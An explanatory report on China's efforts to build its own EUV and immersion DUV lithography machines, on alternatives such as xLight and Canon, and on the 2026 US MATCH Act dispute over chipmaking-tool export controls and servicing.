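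Most of this comes from two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. Another person confirmed to Reuters that recruits worked under false names, an additional source confirmed the Japanese parts, and public documents show the recruitment drive and a series of patents on light sources. The investigation is good evidence that the machine exists but weak evidence of how well it works, because it gives no figures for the power of the light or the quality of the mirrors.

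Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reported in August 2026 that China's EUV prototype had not yet exposed a wafer. In October, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). American officials have raised concerns that one of ASML's EUV machines reached China, though ASML denies shipping one, according to PhoneArena's *US is worried that China got its hands on advanced chipmaking tool*.

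### Light, mirrors and the other hard parts

China has published more figures for the EUV light source than for any other part. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a startup with roots in a Tsinghua University laboratory, showed a prototype that produced just over 15 watts. About 90 percent of the prototype's components are Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

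| Light source | Date | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, pre-production machines | 2010 | 10 watts |
| Gigaphoton (Japan) | 2013 | 20 watts |
| ASML, first volume machines | 2018 | 250 watts |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | By August 2026 | 100 watts |
| Langdao Silex | October 2026 | 15 watts |
| ASML, current machines | 2026 | 600 watts |

ASML's current sources are therefore about 40 times as powerful as Langdao's. ASML needed 250 watts to print about 125 wafers an hour, so 15 watts would print only seven or eight an hour, even with mirrors as good as Zeiss's. But Langdao may not intend this model for printing chips. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) notes that the company's product page lists it as a low-power source. Langdao is developing a high-power version that has passed the proof-of-concept stage, according to HardverFokusz.hu's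 *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026).

The prototype's efficiency is more encouraging for China. It gets 15 watts from a 1,000-watt laser, or 1.5 percent, while ASML's first volume machines got 250 watts from more than 20,000, or at most 1.25 percent. If Langdao measured the light close to the plasma, before any losses, its figure is too high for a fair comparison. Even so, much of the remaining work may be scaling up, which is hard because a more powerful laser creates more heat and more tin debris that dirties the mirrors.

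Developing a powerful EUV light source can take many years, even for a leading supplier of DUV light sources such as Japan's Gigaphoton. Its EUV source reached 20 watts in February 2013, according to *Gigaphoton hits 20W with EUV source* (2013). Nine years later, *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (2022) reported only short runs at just under 300 watts.

Two Chinese research groups have published other ways of producing EUV light. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, leads one group, whose light source converts 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light. A commercial machine would need about 5.5 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. The other group, in Harbin, heats tin mainly with an electric discharge. According to TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, that method is cost-effective for inspecting chips, but it is doubtful that it suits printing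 them.

Mirrors are probably the biggest weakness in China's effort to build an EUV machine. Reuters' sources said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the team could not obtain optics like those from Zeiss. An institute in Changchun got the EUV light to work with the prototype's optical system in early 2025, but the optics still needed considerable work. Small losses compound because the light reflects off each mirror in turn. If each of ten mirrors returned 65 percent of the light instead of 70, less than half as much would reach the wafer. The mirrors also need a nearly perfect shape, or the pattern will blur however strong the light is.

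The stage has to position the wafer to within a nanometre and check its position 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. No such measurement from the Shenzhen machine is public. One indirect clue is a scanner that the Chinese government ordered from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) in December 2025, with a required overlay of 15 nanometres, ten times the limit in the Dutch rule of 2023. But the scanner is an older kind of DUV machine, which doesn't need to be as accurate, so the order may understate what Chinese engineers can do.

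Even less is known about China's EUV masks. A mask is also a multilayer mirror, so progress on the projection mirrors should help. But a single flaw in a mask can appear on every chip printed from it. China would also need its own photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) report in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that Chinese companies have barely begun research on EUV photoresists and supply less than 1 percent of the photoresists for some DUV machines. A Chinese EUV machine might therefore still depend on Japanese photoresist.

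Reliability is hard to judge from prototypes. Langdao says its source can run continuously for more than 100 hours, while chipmakers want machines that run for years. Gigaphoton's main mirror lost up to 0.15 percent of its reflectivity per billion pulses. At ASML's rate of 50,000 droplets a second, a billion pulses take less than six hours, so the mirror could lose nearly a fifth of its reflectivity in a month.

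### When could China produce chips with its own EUV machine?

Low and colleagues use ASML's history to estimate when China could make 5 nm chips with its own EUV machines. They compare the Shenzhen prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years after those shipments, and adding the same interval to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. They also count from the start of each programme. Intel's consortium began in 1997, 23 years before TSMC's 5 nm chips. At the same pace, China would make such chips in 2038 if its effort began in 2015, when it made EUV a national goal, or in 2044 if the serious work began in 2021.

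The Swiss bank UBS also thinks a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Korean specialists interviewed in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, are sceptical too. One, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade other governments that export controls are pointless. Another, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, points out that state-funded projects need to show results.

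These forecasts don't necessarily conflict with the 2030 date from Reuters' sources, because that date was for working chips from a prototype, while Low and colleagues are forecasting large-scale commercial production. ASML says it needed nearly two decades to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips.

China could develop EUV machines faster than ASML did, for several reasons. It knows that tin droplets work, whereas ASML first spent time on xenon. It has also hired ASML veterans and can study second-hand parts. TechInsights' *Huawei announces 5nm* argues that copying a known solution costs far less than inventing it, so a lack of money will not stop Huawei. However, China's suppliers lack the decades of experience that Zeiss and Trumpf had, and its chipmakers may be worse at telling whether a fault comes from the lithography machine or from another step.

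How much AI will speed up development is a large unknown in any forecast based on ASML's past. Low and colleagues expect it to help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, with simulations and perhaps with automated experiments. AI cannot as easily shorten the months it takes to make a mirror or the long test runs that reveal faults.

A date for commercial production may also be later than the date that matters for AI. China could accept a slow machine that no company would buy if it had the choice. With a 100-watt source and mirrors as good as Zeiss's, a machine could print roughly 50 wafers an hour. If it ran 90 percent of the time, it would make

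50 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 394,000

exposures a year. About five such machines could then supply the 2 million exposures that Patel estimates for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. At half that running time, China would need ten. Poor mirrors or inaccurate alignment could still ruin most of the chips, so this is a lower limit, but it makes the early 2030s more important than the commercial forecasts suggest. To have useful machines by about 2032, China would have to progress roughly twice as fast as ASML did.

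### China's immersion DUV machines

China is much closer to replacing ASML in immersion DUV. On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company had started production. The next day, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a startup linked to Huawei. It plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, or 4 and 15 percent of the 131 that ASML sold in 2025.

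In September, the Financial Times reported a higher target of 12 machines from Yuliangsheng by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, so adding the two figures may count some machines twice.

The Chinese machine resembles one that ASML introduced in 2008. It reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning, but nobody has published its speed or overlay accuracy. Chinese chipmakers are testing it on simpler chips and still rely on ASML for production. JP Morgan's analysts told investors that having a handful of machines is very different from producing chips reliably over thousands of wafer runs.

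Reliance on foreign parts also limits China's production of lithography machines. The Financial Times found that Yuliangsheng's machines use Zeiss projection lenses, though Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The newspaper's sources suggested the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market. If they came from working ASML machines, each new Chinese machine would put an old one out of service, and China's total capacity would hardly grow. Many other components come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output in 2026 to delays at Japanese suppliers. Tighter Japanese export controls could slow production further.

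Huawei is trying to fix these weaknesses. Its investment arm has bought into Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics, and Beijing RSLaser, which makes DUV light sources. Huawei also tests the machines on its own production lines and helps suppliers get them into SMIC's factories. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, described this as a "project management role" (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Such a coordinator is valuable because few chipmakers would choose to risk real wafers on an unproven machine.

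UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in volume within two to five years. Low and colleagues expect large-scale use for 7 nm chips, which requires much more precise alignment, in the mid-2030s. China needs few machines for AI chips. About five ASML machines could print all the AI dies that Huawei wants in 2026, so twenty equally good Chinese machines would be ample. Even if the Chinese machines could print only the coarser layers, factories could reserve more of their ASML machines for the finest layers.

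### American and Japanese alternatives

The American company xLight wants to improve ASML's machines rather than replace them. It plans to make EUV light with a free-electron laser, which accelerates electrons to nearly the speed of light and sends them past magnets of alternating polarity. The magnets make the electrons swerve from side to side and give off light. Pipes would carry the light to several ASML machines in nearby factories. Because the laser doesn't use tin plasma, it wouldn't produce tin debris that fouls the mirrors.

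xLight's slides show later versions with up to 3,000 watts. ASML is aiming for more than 1,000 watts from its own sources, so xLight's technology has to beat a moving target. In July 2025 the company raised $40 million and promised a working prototype by 2028, according to van Gerven (2025), in *XLight secures $40M to develop EUV light source*. The US Commerce Department agreed that December to take a stake and invest up to $150 million, as van Gerven (2025) reports in *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*. By August 2026 xLight was seeking a deal with ASML and hoped to sell light as a utility sells electricity (Liang, 2026, *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*).

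If xLight succeeds, chipmakers will need ASML as much as before, or more, because each machine will print faster. Its main commercial threat would be to ASML's own light-source division in San Diego. Washington already has leverage over ASML through that division, so replacing one American source with another might add little to that leverage. A central light source would also add a new risk, because one breakdown could stop every connected machine unless the factory had a backup.

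Substrate is trying to build complete X-ray lithography systems, which would compete directly with ASML's. Low and colleagues consider it more speculative than xLight. X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light, so in principle they can print finer patterns, but they are harder to focus. Companies explored X-ray lithography in earlier decades and gave it up, and Substrate would have to show that its version can print accurately and quickly in a working factory. Even with an excellent light source, it would still need masks, stages and years of testing.

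Canon's nanoimprint machines, made in Japan, press a patterned stamp into a liquid coating on the wafer, and ultraviolet light hardens the coating before the stamp lifts away. The machines don't have to focus light to form the pattern, so they need no EUV source or Zeiss mirrors. However, the stamp touches the wafer, so a trapped particle can spoil the pattern or damage the stamp. The stamp's features must also be as small as those on the chip, whereas a standard EUV mask can have features four times as large. Memory is a more promising use than AI processors, because memory chips contain spare cells that can replace some faulty ones.

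| Effort | What it would do to ASML | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xLight | Supply light to its machines | Prototype due by 2028 |
| Substrate | Compete with complete X-ray machines | Early development |
| Canon | Compete for some fine layers | On the market since 2023 |
| Shenzhen project | Replace its EUV machines in China | Prototype without working chips |
| Aishengna | Replace its immersion DUV machines in China | First machines in testing |

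The American and Japanese efforts would help China only if those countries' governments allowed exports. A successful machine from Substrate or Canon would give chipmakers in allied countries another supplier, which would weaken the Dutch government's position, but it would also give Washington or Tokyo a new technology to withhold from China.

### Did export controls speed up China's programme?

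China was trying to build its own lithography machines long before the Netherlands let ASML's licence lapse in 2019. The government backed the founding of SMEE in 2002 to develop a DUV machine, then started another programme in 2008 after the first fell short. In 2015 it made EUV a national goal. SMEE completed a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has sold very few of the machines. Despite state support, these attempts lacked willing customers. As late as 2023, a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine" in its factory.

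The present effort was organised more recently. China began its large recruitment drive in 2019. The Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier followed in 2021, Yuliangsheng in 2022 and Aishengna in 2023. Low and colleagues date the serious EUV work to around 2021 and attribute it mainly to Huawei, which turned to domestic equipment after losing access to TSMC in September 2020. If they are right, the American rule that cut Huawei off from foreign chips did more than the ban on EUV machines to make Huawei the programme's leader.

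Chinese chip factories have also moved quickly to buy other chipmaking tools from domestic suppliers, whose share of the factories' spending rose from about 10 percent to 35 percent in the three years to 2025. An article in American Affairs argues that the October 2022 controls greatly accelerated domestic toolmakers' efforts to reach leading factories. The memory maker YMTC got about half its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 restrictions, and is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools.

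Government policy explains part of the increase. Beijing had set a target of 30 percent for 2025, and it now requires new production capacity to use at least half domestic equipment. The third phase of China's national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of the areas it aims to fund. Some of that money would probably have been available without export controls, because the government wanted self-sufficiency.

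Chinese suppliers have replaced foreign ones fastest where they already had competitive products. They now supply more than 40 percent of tools for etching and for depositing thin films, but only 18 percent of lithography equipment, mostly for older chips and packaging. This difference is consistent with the argument that export controls gave domestic companies customers, since the American rules heavily restricted etching and deposition tools in 2022 while ASML kept selling many DUV machines. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that lithography machines are harder to build. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* finds that Chinese efforts have not meaningfully narrowed the lithography gap.

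The controls probably sped up Chinese toolmakers while slowing Chinese chipmakers. Reuters' sources on the Shenzhen project said that restrictions had held back China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. The acceleration seems clearest in DUV. It is harder to measure in EUV, because China already wanted its own machine. Counting from the programme's starting date, Low and colleagues estimate that a commercial Chinese EUV machine would arrive between 2038 and 2044. Even if the controls brought it forward from 2044 to 2038, SMIC would still have waited two decades since it reportedly ordered an EUV machine from ASML.

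## The dispute over older machines and the MATCH Act, 2026

In April 2026 Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act. It would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling immersion DUV machines to Chinese companies and to restrict the servicing of machines already in China. Lawmakers have softened it several times since. On 8 December they released a compromise text of the annual defence bill that includes the act. Neither chamber had voted on that text, and the Dutch government was still trying to stop it.

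### What the April bill would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the House version of the MATCH Act on 2 April. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers every immersion DUV machine, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The Dutch rules exclude machines with an overlay above 2.40 nanometres, and officials in The Hague judge each application separately. The bill also lists several etching and deposition tools, including those that make the vertical connections in stacks of memory chips.

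The restrictions on this equipment would apply across China. A Chinese company could not buy an immersion machine even for a factory that makes chips for washing machines, because the same machine can print layers of an AI processor if its owner moves it or uses it to make a different product. Factories that foreign companies already run in China would be exempt.

A second set of restrictions would cover almost anything made with American technology that is destined for particular factories. These are factories that make advanced chips or have links to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The restrictions would also cover Chinese makers of chipmaking tools, so the bill would block parts for Chinese DUV machines as well as finished machines from ASML.

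Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. The Commerce and State Departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking concrete steps. They would then have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had complied, or name those that had not. Without that certification, they would have to issue rules that:

- restrict covered machines from the countries they named, by claiming authority over the whole machine or by limiting how its maker may use American components;
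- require a licence for servicing at the listed factories, and refuse it;
- prohibit exports from those countries to the listed factories of anything that American law can reach.

The MATCH Act would apply American controls to a foreign product if it contained any controlled American content or a chip presumably made with American technology. That includes nearly all modern machinery. Rep. Goodlander's office's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* describes this as applying the Foreign Direct Product Rule. If ASML or the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron kept servicing machines in defiance of the law, the United States could in theory fine them, seize assets or cut them off from American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

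American officials already have the power to impose such rules. The bill would require them to use it, so Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* treats it as a limit on the Commerce Department as much as on China. An ally can hope to talk a president out of imposing threatened rules, but that would be harder if the law required them.

### How the text changed

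The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, is just as strict but puts more emphasis on diplomacy. Its sponsors call an agreement with allies "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" and suggest offering incentives. Before acting alone, American officials would have to certify, country by country, that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would damage national security.

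Baumgartner then rewrote the House bill. The main changes are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The Foreign Affairs Committee amended this text further and approved it on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act*. In June, Baumgartner proposed adding a similar text to the defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

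| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | Committee draft, 22 April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Export licences | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing licences | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Required, standard unclear | Required, standard unclear |
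| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years | After five years |

The change to servicing may matter most. Under the April bills, officials would have refused every application. The later drafts require a licence but don't state a policy of refusal. They also require officials to certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". That phrase could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports, or only that American and allied companies must receive equal treatment. The Commerce Department could probably use this ambiguity to keep Dutch engineers working in China if it wanted to.

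The later drafts also identify the machines by their numbers on the American control list instead of naming immersion lithography. This seems to change little for ASML, because the drafters removed a condition that, on the control list, concerns overlay. Hua Hong gained more, because its factories would face the strictest rules only if they made advanced chips. They might soon do so, since the company has been told to adopt SMIC's 7 nm-class processes.

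The June text adds consultation with allies and lets officials send their certifications to Congress confidentially. An ally could therefore tighten its rules without the United States announcing it publicly, as under the unpublished understanding of January 2023.

Allowing more time for diplomacy also gives Chinese companies longer to buy. The drafters acknowledge this by requiring anyone who grants an extension to explain what the United States has done to prevent stockpiling. The 240 days are not much shorter than the ten months' notice that let Chinese companies stockpile in 2023. Limits on servicing would make a stockpile less useful this time, but only if officials enforced them strictly.

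### Why a machine needs its maker

The bill defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, remote troubleshooting, staff training and maintenance advice. An immersion machine needs all of these because several of its parts wear out or drift during use.

The machine's 193-nanometre light comes from a gas laser. The electrical discharge that produces each pulse slowly erodes the electrodes and contaminates the gas, so technicians have to replace parts and refill the chamber. If the laser weakens, the machine must expose each area for longer and prints fewer wafers. The lens changes shape slightly as it warms, and software has to correct for this. Field engineers measure test wafers, adjust the stages and find out whether an error comes from the lens, the laser or the software. A chipmaker's own staff can do some of this work, but they may lack spare parts,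 diagnostic software or experience with rare faults.

Small losses multiply. Suppose a well-maintained machine prints 275 wafers an hour, runs 90 percent of the time and has to repeat 5 percent of its exposures because of poor alignment. Its useful output, averaged over the day, is

275 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 235 wafers an hour.

If the speed falls to 200, the running time to 60 percent and the share of good exposures to 80 percent, the result is

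200 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 96 wafers an hour.

In this illustrative example, output drops by almost 60 percent, although none of the three figures falls by more than a third. Advanced chips would be affected sooner than simple ones because multi-patterning leaves little room for misalignment. A machine that can no longer print SMIC's finest wires may still work well for car chips.

Little public evidence shows how fast the decline would be. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, forecasts that ending servicing could make Huawei's machines obsolete "within a few years". The closest thing to a test is the October 2022 US rule restricting support for advanced Chinese factories, which did not stop SMIC from introducing a denser process three years later. But ASML's engineers in Europe and Asia could keep working on its lithography machines, so the rule is better evidence about etching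 and deposition tools, which Chinese companies find easier to replace.

China could also slow the decline by taking parts from some machines to repair others, buying on the second-hand market and hiring engineers who have worked for ASML. Making AI chips takes only a small part of the fleet. If China has 200 immersion machines and their combined output halves every year once servicing ends, after five years they could still do the work of about six fully working machines. About five such machines could print all the AI dies that Huawei wants in 2026. If the government gave those dies priority, makers of ordinary chips would suffer most.

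That calculation counts only exposures. If alignment deteriorated on every machine at once, China could still have plenty of capacity, but none of it precise enough to make AI processors. A servicing ban would therefore harm Chinese AI much more if the machines lost precision before output fell, and nobody outside ASML and its customers is well placed to know which would happen first.

### The alleged EUV machine

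In June, while lawmakers were working on the defence bill, Bloomberg reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that one of their EUV machines might have reached China. That would seriously breach the export controls. According to *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China after report*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, ASML replied that it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China" or any component specially designed for one.

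Very little public evidence supports Lutnick's claim. Senior officials told Bloomberg that they had evidence about something ASML had shipped, according to Feedbagel's *US officials claim ASML's advanced chip tool may be in China*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. But as far as is publicly known, they have not released a shipping record, a photograph or a location. The account of the meetings comes from anonymous sources. The Edge Singapore, which carried Bloomberg's report, adds that it was unclear what the administration wanted from ASML, which was now "trying to prove a negative".

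A complete machine would be hard to lose because ASML employees have to maintain it constantly. There are so few of these machines that ASML could nearly prove none is missing by accounting for every one. The company also has little reason to risk its export licences for one Chinese sale when it cannot meet demand elsewhere.

ASML's denial covers what ASML itself has shipped, but the builders of the Shenzhen prototype reportedly used second-hand ASML parts. If American officials had traced EUV parts that somebody else resold, Lutnick and ASML could both be describing something real. That is speculation, but it requires fewer assumptions than a missing machine does.

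SMIC could make only limited use of even a complete EUV machine without ASML's engineers. The machine would probably be more useful to the Shenzhen team as a model to copy. The allegation also does little to support the MATCH Act, despite its timing. Selling EUV machines to China is already forbidden, so a smuggled one would be an argument for better enforcement, not for new limits on DUV.

### The sponsors' case

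Supporters of the bill base their case on China's dependence on foreign machines to make AI chips. FDD Action points out that the Dutch and Japanese rules let Chinese chipmakers import hundreds of older DUV machines, which they used with multi-patterning to make advanced processors. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without such tools "China can't make their own chips", and probably could not for years.

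Mast's claim is too strong if it refers to new machines, because the ones already in China can print far more AI dies than Huawei needs. Stopping sales would limit growth more than current production, especially in memory. High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output more than the supply of dies does, and CXMT needs more lithography machines to expand. The sponsors mostly talk about processors, but the bill might slow Chinese AI more by holding back CXMT than by limiting processor production.

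They also argue that the current rules are unfair to American toolmakers, which face stricter controls than their Dutch and Japanese competitors and so lose Chinese customers to them. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, published by Rep. Baumgartner's office, Congressman Rich McCormick says the bill would close the gaps and make allies stand "shoulder-to-shoulder with us". Wennink had made the opposite complaint about the EUV restrictions. Both complaints have some basis, since each country's controls apply to the machines its own companies make best.

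The case for a nationwide rule is stronger than the case for one based on lists of companies. Under a list-based rule, officials can restrict a factory only after they learn that it makes advanced chips, which a Chinese company has every reason to hide. Banning sales of immersion machines to all Chinese-owned factories would remove the need to identify which ones make advanced chips, but many factories that make harmless chips would also lose their supplier.

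### Dutch and European resistance

The Dutch government's main objection is that the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies may sell to China. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Jetten and the foreign trade minister, Sjoerdsma, promised to do "everything in their power" to have the proposal scrapped. Sjoerdsma planned to be in Washington on 9 and 10 December for talks. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had said the week before that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on one another.

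The bill would undo the 2024 compromise, under which ASML applies to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to sell its older immersion machines. Under the later House drafts, one step the Commerce Department could take is to remove exemptions for allied countries, in which case a Dutch licence would no longer be enough.

The Netherlands could keep its formal authority by adopting the American rules as its own, but Congress would still have decided what they say. The Dutch also have reason to worry about the precedent. If one controlled American component lets the United States control a machine built in Veldhoven, it becomes harder to object when China claims control over a motor because of its magnets, as it did in October 2025.

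Šefčovič's point about consultation also matters for enforcement. American officials can see what leaves San Diego, but they know much less about which Dutch engineer repaired which machine in Shanghai. They would need Dutch help to enforce limits on servicing, and the Dutch government would presumably help more willingly if it had agreed to them. The sponsors reply that Washington has tried persuasion for years, and that each agreement came so late that China had time to stock up first.

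### What ASML could lose

China accounted for about 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to LatestLY's *US lawmakers introduce bipartisan MATCH Act to tighten semiconductor equipment exports*. ASML's sales that year were about €32.7 billion, so China's share would be almost €11 billion, or about €8 billion if the percentage refers to machines alone. IO+ gives a share of about one-fifth, which would be roughly €9 billion of the €44 billion to €45 billion that ASML expects for 2026.

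The bill would put only part of that sum at risk. ASML could still sell dry DUV machines to many Chinese factories that make older chips, and could supply foreign-owned factories in China as before. It is also growing quickly elsewhere, and its total sales are expected to rise by about €12 billion in 2026, which is more than its entire Chinese business. Losing China would hurt ASML but not endanger it. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose Chinese sales.

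ASML's more serious argument, which Wennink has made, is that pressure would speed up China's efforts to make its own machines. A ban on all immersion machines would test this prediction more severely than any earlier measure, because Chinese chipmakers would have to use domestic machines in production, not just try them out. Each wafer they ran would help the toolmakers find faults.

The bill would also cut off the foreign parts that Chinese toolmakers still need, which partly answers this objection. But small parts that traders can easily resell are much harder to block than lithography machines.

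China is far from meeting the Senate bill's standard for making a tool in sufficient volume, which is the ability to meet 75 percent of demand from China and the other restricted countries. Chinese buyers probably received about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024. Aishengna's target of 20 for 2027 would meet 22 percent of that demand, even if its machines were as good. But the House bill would expire after five years, by which time UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in volume. If UBS is right, the ban would hurt China most in its early years and might have little effect by the end. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much one values delaying Chinese AI by a few years, and on how much of China's domestic effort would have gone ahead without the ban. Much of it probably would have, given Beijing's own purchasing rules.

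### Chinese retaliation and the defence bill

China objected as soon as the MATCH Act looked likely to pass the House, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. In July lawmakers moved to add the act to the defence bill, along with a bill giving Congress power over exports of advanced AI chips and another requiring companies to track their chips. Sen. Banks's office (2026) noted significant opposition to all three from the technology industry. The House passed its version of the defence bill later that month by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams (2026) in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*.

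China could retaliate with its existing export controls. It could let its suspensions of the rare-earth rules and of the presumption of denial for gallium lapse in January 2027, or slow magnet licences for ASML's suppliers. The Netherlands and Japan could then suffer for a law they had opposed, particularly if they adopted the American controls as their own national rules. China's reaction is hard to predict because its responses to earlier American chip controls were uneven.

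For a few days in December, the bill seemed likely to be delayed until the next year. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said it was too broad and might not make it into the defence bill without changes. On 8 December the House published the text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text does include the MATCH Act and that the House could vote the same week.

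Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said the new version was softer than the original. It would still require a ban on using American technology in exports to China of several critical advanced tools that companies may now sell there. The House and Senate must pass the defence bill before the president can sign it. If they did so by 31 December and the June timetable applied, allies would have until 28 August 2027 to adopt their own controls, or until 27 October with an extension. If the chambers remove the MATCH Act, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Gallego expects enough support for further limits on China's access to chip technology.
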